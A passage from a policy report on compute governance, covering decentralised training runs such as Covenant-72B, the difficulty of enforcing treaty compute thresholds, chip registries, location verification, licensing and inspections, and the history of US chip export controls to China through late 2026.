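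Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rival states to be able to disable a dangerous project by sabotage, which is easier if the project depends on one campus. A training run that can continue after losing a site would be harder to stop. Google designed its new method to keep training when hardware fails. In testing, training continued after the loss of entire groups of chips, and the system brought them back in once they recovered. In simulations with very frequent failures, the system spent 88% of its time on useful training, compared with 27% for the conventional method.

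### How far internet networks have got

When Epoch AI reviewed decentralised training in December 2025, the largest completed runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute was growing fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink about fourfold a year and close in roughly five years (Epoch AI estimates five and a half).

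Epoch AI doubts that the trend will last that long. It expects bandwidth to be manageable and thinks the main obstacle is getting enough chips. It judges how large a network could become by looking at two earlier projects that pooled computers on a huge scale.

One is folding@home, in which volunteers donate computing time to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Over 100 days, that comes to

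(2.43 × 10¹⁸) × (8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is similar to what GPT-4 took. Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins is a very different kind of work from training a model, so the figure is only a rough guide to scale. If the machines managed 40% of that speed in training, they would still reach about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The other is Bitcoin, whose miners run about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money would buy a gigawatt-scale AI data centre, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin attracts that much hardware because mining is profitable. A decentralised AI project would need a comparable way to pay its contributors, which is difficult if it gives the finished model away.

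Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that the networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. It thinks the present growth could last three to six years. That estimate looks high, because at 20-fold a year even 3,000-fold growth would take less than three years.

### Covenant-72B and its successors

Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, is a good test of the trend. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND formula. Anyone could join the run without approval and earn rewards through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network. Software checked whether each contribution improved the model on a small sample of data and left out the poor ones. At least 70 participants joined during the run, with about 17 active at a time on average. Their chips computed for 20 minutes and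 then exchanged results for about 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier run on a model a seventh of the size.

Covenant-72B is also much better than its predecessors. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, while INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%, and K2, a model trained in an ordinary data centre with slightly more compute than Covenant-72B, scored within a tenth of a point of that. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are not fully controlled, since the models learned from different data.

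Llama 2 dates from 2023, however. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer in early 2026 should have been able to match Llama 2 with about a fifteenth of its compute, but Covenant-72B used more than half. The method works at this scale, but the model was weak for its date. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, calls it a long way from the frontier and notes that the run used perhaps 160 chips, while frontier models were using tens or hundreds of thousands.

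No larger decentralised run seems to have finished since Covenant-72B. Growth of 20-fold a year would have produced one about nine times its size by December 2026. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans for a far bigger model on the same part of the Bittensor network, but the model published there afterwards, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has only 10 billion parameters. The field has so few runs that a nine-month gap may be only a pause.

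A lack of money could explain a pause in decentralised training. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading start-ups in decentralised AI had raised a total of about $145 million, while Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of servers costs about $44 billion. One of the start-ups, Prime Intellect, had hoped to train models as good as OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025. It ran its next large project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised cluster.

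Other developers are trying to let people with cheaper hardware take part. Every participant in Covenant-72B had to hold the whole model, which took equipment that rents for about $50 an hour, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. These developers instead give each machine a few layers of the network and have it pass its results to the next machine. This gets relatively easier as models grow, because doubling the width of a model roughly quadruples the computation but only doubles the data passed between machines. Pluralis used over 1,700 consumer-grade graphics cards around the world to train a model with 7.5 billion parameters. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, tried the approach on a model with 100 billion parameters and got about 65% of the speed of comparable machines in one data centre. It stopped after two days because of the cost, by which point it had used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a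 700th of Covenant-72B's total. Macrocosmos also chose the machines itself, so the run did not test whether the system can cope with unreliable outside participants.

Networks of gaming computers would also fall outside the controls that Sastry and colleagues propose, which cover only specialised AI chips.

### Why a fixed threshold is easier to reach than the frontier

Epoch AI expects the companies that train the most capable models to keep using enormous sites, which is reassuring for regulators who want to supervise those models. A treaty that bans training above a fixed amount of compute would be harder to enforce, because small developers can get closer to that limit even as they fall further behind the frontier each year, and the limit stays the same until governments agree to lower it.

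| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | 0.06 times | Internet |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 0.48 times | Internet |
| Marin's largest model | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 times | Centralised |
| Folding@home's peak speed for 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 times | Internet (hypothetical) |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times | Centralised |
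| A network as valuable as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10²⁷ | 3,000 times | Internet (hypothetical) |

Covenant-72B used about half the training compute that MIRI's limit allows, and about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4, the largest run whose size Epoch AI had been able to estimate by mid-2026. The limit is now low enough that Marin, an open research project, can exceed it with donated computing, although its training is not decentralised. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run that uses two and a half times the limit and is still about 200 times smaller than Grok 4.

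Decentralised training threatens the most cautious treaties first, because they set low compute limits to leave a safety margin. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four treaty proposals that would ban training above a stated amount of compute: one at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. A network like folding@home could exceed the two lowest limits but would not come near 10²⁷.

The danger of breaking a limit depends on how much compute it takes to train an AGI. Suppose again that it takes 10²⁷ FLOP at first and that the requirement falls threefold a year. A network that never grew beyond the size of folding@home could train an AGI after about three and a half years, or a little over five if dispersal makes training six times less efficient. If the requirement fell tenfold a year, it would take about two and a half years even with that loss of efficiency. Frontier companies would be far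 ahead by then, but that would help only if they used their lead for defence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that frontier training could also become harder to detect physically within a decade if methods for dispersed training keep scaling.

Later stages of training may move out of large data centres sooner than pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that score well. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which separate machines can do with little contact, even if their copies of the model are a few updates out of date. Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2 from an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines generating attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it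 started from, though distributing the training may not have been the cause.

Still, MIRI's draft looks most vulnerable on further training of existing models, which it would cap at 10²³ FLOP. Covenant-72B has already been trained over the internet with nearly five times that much compute. A similar network could start from a published model and skip the initial training, which takes most of the compute.

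Governments would have some power over a public training network. A project that recruits strangers has to be easy to find, so the police can find it too. Covenant-72B recorded its participants' activity on a public blockchain and passed their updates through a commercial storage service, which a court could order to stop handling them. A ban would also deter many contributors, and a network that loses most of its members trains very slowly. Kryś and colleagues think this power may weaken, because some developers want networks that no single person or company can shut down. No developer had fully achieved this by 2025.

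Spreading out a training run also doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs, and usually increases it. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to stay relevant, since a country short of chips cannot make up the shortage by dispersing the ones it has. The rules most at risk are those that apply only to chips gathered in one place. Peter Barnett, citing Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), suggests that limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough to protect these rules.

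## Whether governments can count and locate AI chips

If developers can spread a training run across many sites, inspectors need to locate chips as well as large buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a MIRI review, recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because the data centres may be hard to find but every AI chip is made in one of a small number of factories.

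The review concludes that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, but most other ways of checking an agreement need years of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* similarly finds that the mechanisms a treaty between rivals would need most are the least developed. It rates 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale from usable now to speculative, and the table gives its ratings for the main ones.

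| Mechanism | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Count the chips at a known site | Usable now |
| Chip registry | Records who owns each chip and where it should be | Some engineering needed |
| Location by signal delay | Shows roughly where a chip is | Some engineering needed, or research if it must resist serious tampering |
| Customer checks | Show who rents large amounts of computing | Some engineering needed |
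| Renewable licences | Disable a chip whose licence lapses | Research needed |
| On-chip metering | Counts the operations a chip performs | Research needed |

### Registries

A registry would give every AI chip a permanent identifier and record each time it is sold, moved or destroyed. The factory is the best place to start the record, because fewer than two dozen plants could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or better in 2023. A printed serial number can be copied, so some researchers want to identify chips by the tiny random differences that manufacturing leaves in their circuits. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the security of this method needs more work, but governments can already use customs data to spot suspicious flows of chips between countries.

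A new registry could cover most chips fairly quickly, because five American companies own most of the world's AI compute and presumably keep good records of it. The rest is spread over many more owners, some of whom will resell their chips. Unless somebody checks where the chips are, the registry will be out of date for any chip that an owner moves or sells without reporting it.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

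One way to check a chip's location remotely is to time its reply to a message. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key it holds and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so a round trip of t milliseconds means that the chip is at most

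d = 200 × t ÷ 2 km

from the landmark. A 10-millisecond round trip places it within about 1,000 km. Replies to several landmarks give several circles, and the chip must be somewhere in the area where they overlap.

An owner can make a chip seem farther from a landmark than it is by delaying its replies, but can't make it seem nearer, because nothing the owner does will make the replies travel faster. Suppose a chip registered in Singapore is really in Beijing, about 4,500 km away. A signal sent over fibre from a landmark in Singapore would take at least 45 milliseconds to reach the chip and return, while a chip in the city could answer in one or two.

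It is harder to tell which side of a border a chip is on. Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 800 km from Hanoi, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Hanoi doesn't show which country the chip is in. A two-millisecond reply would rule out Guangzhou. Radio signals travel through air faster than signals travel through fibre, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a government that suspected somebody of using a radio link would have to allow for a distance of up to 1,500 km with a 10-millisecond reply.

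In practice cables bend, network equipment adds delays and the chip needs time to sign the number. Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km to the radius. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, a timing error of a third of a millisecond. That is enough to tell most countries apart but not neighbouring data centres. The method also can't identify the chip's user, who might be renting it from another continent.

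*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the method would need several dozen landmarks and cost less than $1 million over several years, and notes that the H100 already has a secure area that could sign the replies. The main weakness is that anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could fake its location, as Scher and Thiergart warn. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method against a rival state.

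### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool uses signal delays and server data to judge whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool was optional for data-centre operators when Nvidia introduced it in 2025. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require it for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia will also keep checking chips at customers' sites.

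The tool covers a small part of the world's stock of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A hundred thousand chips are less than 1% of that if each counts as one H100, and perhaps 2% if most are newer models. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and no list of the chips it covers. The tool relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and not on the H100.

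The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require such checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Under the version a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require a way of detecting diverted chips, "to the maximum extent practicable". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, statements from companies and location signals. The department could choose the weakest of these, so the law might lead to worldwide location checks or only to signed statements from companies.

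The industry's public position on whether tracking would work differs from what Nvidia has reportedly said in private. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could of course track chips, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia's decision to impose its own tool suggests that at least basic tracking is practical. Three companies that develop location technology urged Congress to pass the bill and acknowledged that they would benefit, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying an NBC report.

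By early December 2026 the bill was close to passing. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott's approval as the last one needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, more cautiously put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass at up to 65% (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

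Even a strict version would cover only chips outside the United States. That suits a denial regime, but a treaty that also bound American companies would need a way for other countries to check the chips in American data centres.

### Licences that chips must renew

A government can learn from a location check that a chip has gone missing, but the check doesn't stop the chip from working. The renewable licences that Sastry and colleagues describe would eventually slow or stop the missing chip.

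In the most detailed design that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews, thousands of tiny security circuits are scattered across the chip, so an attacker has to defeat a great many of them. Each circuit controls an essential piece of logic and has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. A signed message from the regulator tops up the allowance. If the allowance runs out, the circuit blocks that logic and the chip starts to fail. Each circuit takes up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. According to the paper, 40,000 is probably too few once designers add defences against physical attacks.

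Another proposal would slow unlicensed chips to 1% of their normal speed, so it would take 1,600 unlicensed H100s to do the work of 16 licensed ones.

How secure a licence has to be depends on who is trying to get round it. Companies that want to avoid fees or paperwork will mostly look for flaws in the software, which existing security features can largely address. A criminal group with good equipment might attack the chip's circuits directly. A state with a specialised laboratory can probably defeat any single chip, but defeating thousands this way would be too slow to be practical. The greater danger is that a state secretly alters the design or manufacturing process, compromising every chip in a production run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore argues that, since no chip can be made tamper-proof, the aim should be to ensure that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can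 find later, as nuclear safeguards do.

Licences would also take a long time to introduce. The paper cites an estimate that this kind of hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it will fall 420- to 6,600-fold in that time. If governments begin a licence scheme only after AGI becomes an obvious danger, it will probably arrive too late to matter much.

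The political obstacles may be worse, because whoever issues the licences can switch off another country's data centres, and few governments would give Washington that power. Chinese officials have already warned Nvidia against adding tracking features or back doors, and the company says its GPUs contain no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors", according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. Designers have suggested requiring several governments to approve each licence or shutdown. That would make the power harder to abuse, but one government might be able to protect its own violators by refusing to approve a shutdown.

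### Customer checks by cloud companies

A developer that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them without the chips leaving their registered location. Cloud companies could check large customers much as banks do, by verifying their identity, their ultimate owners and what they plan to use the computing for.

Cloud companies already have most of the information needed, because they record which chips each customer uses and for how long in order to bill them. One proposal in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* would have these companies add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total passes some fraction of a legal threshold. They would not need to see the customer's code or data.

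They could also try to tell from power use and network traffic whether a customer is training a model. In tests, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but at that rate a company with 100,000 computing jobs would misjudge about 5,000 of them. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who are trying to disguise their work.

The most serious gap is that no company can see what a customer runs at other companies. A training run of 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, the amount of compute used to train an older language model called BLOOM, could in theory be divided into 58 jobs of 10²² FLOP at different providers, none of which would notice anything unusual. The providers would have to share information to detect the full run, and some will be in countries that do not require this.

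*Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia now requires neoclouds to hand over lists of their customers before it allocates any chips. A new American rule on remote access gives Nvidia another reason to ask. But its power to demand these lists depends on the chip shortage, and none of these checks apply to a developer that owns its chips.

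### Inspections

Inspections need no new technology. Officials visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart think governments with enough political will could use this kind of access to make up for much of the technology that isn't ready. However, while inspectors can closely watch a few dozen enormous sites, a treaty with a limit of 16 chips could require them to visit thousands of small ones.

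Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the House version of the bill calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or made at short notice. A chip owner who knows when an audit is coming can prepare for it. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the criticism seems right, and the Commerce Department could fix the problem when it writes the rules.

Electricity use can help inspectors decide which sites to visit, but it can't show whether a building full of processors is training a model or forecasting the weather. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often monitoring electricity use raises false alarms.

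Counting chips also doesn't show what they have been used for. Scher and Thiergart suggest that each data centre keep a log of its chips' work, and that inspectors verify enough of the log to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Inspectors might rerun parts of the declared work on computers that both sides trust, although no such shared facility exists yet.

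Larger sites are easier to find, but inspectors have to account for a larger share of their chip-hours to rule out a training run of a given size. At the 490 trillion useful operations per second per chip in the European Commission's example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 570,000 chip-hours. A site with 1,000 H100s has 8.76 million chip-hours a year, so inspectors would have to account for about 93.5% of them to rule out such a run. The figure rises to 99.4% with 10,000 chips and 99.94% with 100,000.

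MIRI's treaty would let inspectors limit the connections between chips, which would reduce the need for such exact accounting. In one arrangement that Scher and Thiergart consider promising, chips are divided into groups of 128, with fast links within each group and a very slow link to everything outside it. Training methods that need less communication between chips would weaken this safeguard.

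### How many chips have gone missing

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That wide range is evidence that governments cannot count chips well today. According to Faisal, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China.

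Prosecutions give firmer figures for individual cases. In 2025 a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, these sums would buy roughly 5,000 and 80,000 chips. These are crude estimates because prices vary and servers contain other expensive parts.

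Whether these numbers are large depends on the purpose of the controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a view that most assessments find diversion to be "relatively small and insignificant". That is reasonable if the aim is to preserve an American lead, because even 140,000 chips are less than 1% of the world's stock, but much less so if the aim is to stop anyone from training a particular model. 5,000 H100s running for 100 days at the speed in the Commission's example could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the limit in MIRI's treaty. One developer with all 140,000 could do about 6 × 10²⁶ in the same time, slightly more than xAI used for Grok 4.

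### What share of chips a registry must cover

The same arithmetic shows how complete a registry has to be. In 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds, the number of H100s needed for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is

10²⁴ ÷ (4.9 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 240

If n is the number of chips the run needs, S is the world's stock and a is the share of all unregistered chips that one group could gather, then the registry must cover at least

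1 − n ÷ (a × S)

of the stock. The table uses a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents. One column makes the worst assumption, that a single group could gather every unregistered chip, and the other assumes that it could gather 1% of them.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Coverage needed if one group gets every unregistered chip | Coverage needed if it gets 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
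| 10²⁷ | 240,000 | 98.4% | None |
| 10²⁶ | 24,000 | 99.84% | 84% |
| 10²⁵ | 2,400 | 99.98% | 98.4% |
| 10²⁴ | 240 | 99.998% | 99.84% |

The 1% figure is only an illustration, but a figure close to it is more realistic than the worst case, since unregistered chips would be scattered among owners who don't cooperate. A state could probably gather a larger share from within its own territory.

A registry that covered 90% of chips would therefore stop secret runs of 10²⁶ FLOP fairly well but runs of 10²⁵ poorly. Preventing runs of 10²⁴ would take a registry that missed fewer than one chip in 600, which is hard to achieve for goods that people resell, repair and throw away. Each tenfold fall in the compute needed for AGI cuts by a factor of ten the number of chips a registry can miss and still prevent a secret run.

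### Chips already sold and gaming cards

New chips are easier to track than existing ones, because a government can make the manufacturer register each one before it leaves the factory. The 15 million H100-equivalents already sold have no such record, and most have no location software. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to add some protection to an existing chip by attaching a secure processor to it, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. Officials would still have to find each chip to attach the processor.

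Waiting for old chips to become obsolete is of limited help if falling compute requirements make each working chip more useful. If the world's stock doubled every year, the chips sold by the end of 2025 would make up a sixteenth of it four years later, but the number still working might not have fallen much. If the compute needed to train a given capability fell threefold a year over the same period, each of those chips could contribute as much towards that capability as 81 could at the start.

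Consumer graphics cards are harder still to count and locate, because Sastry and colleagues would leave them out of the controls. These cards have less memory and slower connections than data-centre chips, which makes them awkward for training large models. If a gaming card does a tenth of the useful work of an H100, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days would take about 2,400 cards, before counting the losses from spreading them out. Pluralis has already trained a much smaller model on more than 1,700 cards.

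Governments could require a licence to own several hundred gaming graphics cards, and shops could report bulk orders. These rules would catch a single careless buyer, but not a network of volunteers who each own one card. A registry that covered those volunteers would have to include millions of people who bought their cards to play games.

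## Whether governments keep the controls they adopt: US chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

To control compute, a government must be able to count and locate chips and must also remain willing to restrict them. A control that could have worked for another ten years still ends if officials trade it away in a negotiation. The United States has restricted exports of AI chips to China since October 2022, and its record is the best evidence so far of how long such controls survive politically. The US government tightened the controls for two and a half years, loosened them through most of 2025 and tightened them again in November 2026.

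### Chips designed to fit under the limits

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces American export rules, released controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment. It revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau aimed to limit the computing power that Chinese companies could use to build frontier models.

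Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both, so the company slowed the chip's connections from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, kept its computing speed the same and sold it in China as the A800. It later turned the H100 into the H800 in much the same way. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including some 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

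The October 2023 revision dropped the limit on connections, so slowing them no longer helped. It set the main limit at 4,800 units of total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

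Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,400. It has 15% of the H100's computing speed but more memory, which makes it poor for training large models but good for running them. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, had warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the limit, the government would control the new chip the next day. But the H20 stayed on sale for more than a year.

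The Biden administration kept adding restrictions until it left office. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) closed the Chinese market to high-bandwidth memory.

### A worldwide rule that nobody enforced

The most ambitious of these rules, the AI Diffusion Rule, came in January 2025, a week before the change of president. It required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world. Companies in 18 close allies would have faced few limits, and China would have remained cut off. About 120 countries in between would have had caps, with a basic allowance of 790 million TPP each up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The law firm Jenner & Block writes in *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that the rule also aimed to keep most AI data centres in the United States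 and allied countries.

The rule also included the first US export control on model weights, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. On 13 May the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The bureau called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would stifle American innovation. Nvidia had strongly opposed the rule, and foreign governments had also objected. The rule capped chip exports to some NATO members, including Poland.

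The bureau promised a simpler replacement but took 18 months to produce one. It sent a draft to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Diffusion Rule formally remained in the regulations throughout. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked GAO in November 2025 whether the press release that suspended the rule was itself a rule. If it was, the administration should have submitted it to Congress, which could have voted to overturn it.

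The Reuters report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) finds that the delay let billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips flow to data centres that Chinese AI companies were using. Those companies could not import the chips, but they could rent them in Malaysia or Thailand.

### Licences for a share of the revenue

The Trump administration at first tightened the controls on China itself. In April 2025 it told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, which amounted to a ban. Members of Congress from both parties had asked for this after DeepSeek released R1, because they thought H20s were helping Chinese developers catch up. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the ban began, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use.

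The ban lasted about three months. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, lobbied President Trump in person, and in July the company said the government had promised to grant licences. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the decision to a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. In August the administration added a condition that Nvidia and AMD pay the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. Critics pointed out that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and questioned how a payment would reduce the danger posed by the chips.

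Nvidia sold very few H20s under this arrangement because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying them. Its sales of the chip were about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business that those companies owned at least half of, which made it harder for them to buy through subsidiaries. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea at the end of October, and within two weeks the bureau had suspended the new rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

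In December 2025 Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. This time the government would take 25% of the proceeds, which Trump called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect by replacing the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

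The Federal Register lists the new policy's conditions. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and production for China could not displace production for American buyers. The Chinese buyer also had to screen its customers to avoid renting the chips to a prohibited company.

The table gives the best Nvidia AI chip that Chinese buyers could legally import in each period.

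| Period | Chip | TPP | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 15,800 | None, but slower connections than the H100 |
| Early 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 2,400 | None |
| April to July 2025 | None | | The H20 needed a licence, and Nvidia could not get one |
| August to December 2025 | H20 | 2,400 | Licence, 15% of revenue |
| From January 2026 | H200 | 15,800 | Licence, 25% of proceeds, limit on volume |

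By January 2026 the United States was again letting China buy chips with the computing speed it had allowed before October 2023. The H200 is a better chip than the H800, which was banned that month, because it has more memory and its connections run at full speed. The administration could answer that China was still behind because American companies had moved on to Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips. That is a fair defence of a policy meant to preserve a lead, but a poor defence of one meant to prevent a given capability. If the compute needed for a capability falls by two-thirds each year, an H200 sold in January 2026 contributed about 12 times as much towards it as an H800 would have in October 2023.

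Chinese companies bought many H200s. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That is almost as much as the $2.5 billion of servers and technology in the smuggling case the Justice Department brought in March. At the 2025 H100 price of about $31,000, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 77,000 chips. If one developer ran them all for 100 days at the speed in the European Commission's example, they would perform about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, two-thirds of the compute used to train Grok 4.

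### The reversal of November 2026

Pressure in Congress to tighten the controls had grown since the summer. In July 2026 lawmakers added three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften them (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). When Trump and Xi met in September, Senate Democrats held a news conference to press Trump on the controls (Roll Call, 2026, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*).

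A scandal involving Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, then changed the balance. Megaspeed had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, and press reports alleged that it had channelled more than $7.5 billion of them to Chinese companies through its subsidiaries. At the 2025 price, that would be about 240,000 H100s. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Indonesian officials raided a Megaspeed subsidiary and found unused server racks with the GPUs missing. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang resigned in November after reports of an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of contact with a Chinese spy agency. Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later.

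The scandal exposed a dispute within the administration. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not done so. Days after Huang resigned, the Bureau of Industry and Security released a new rule with an unusual statement. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Trump told reporters that one side wanted to be friendly with China and the other wanted a blowup, and that both views were acceptable.

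The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), AI goes by the name "Super Intelligence", after an executive order that changed the official term, so the phrase there covers ordinary AI. The rule makes four main changes:

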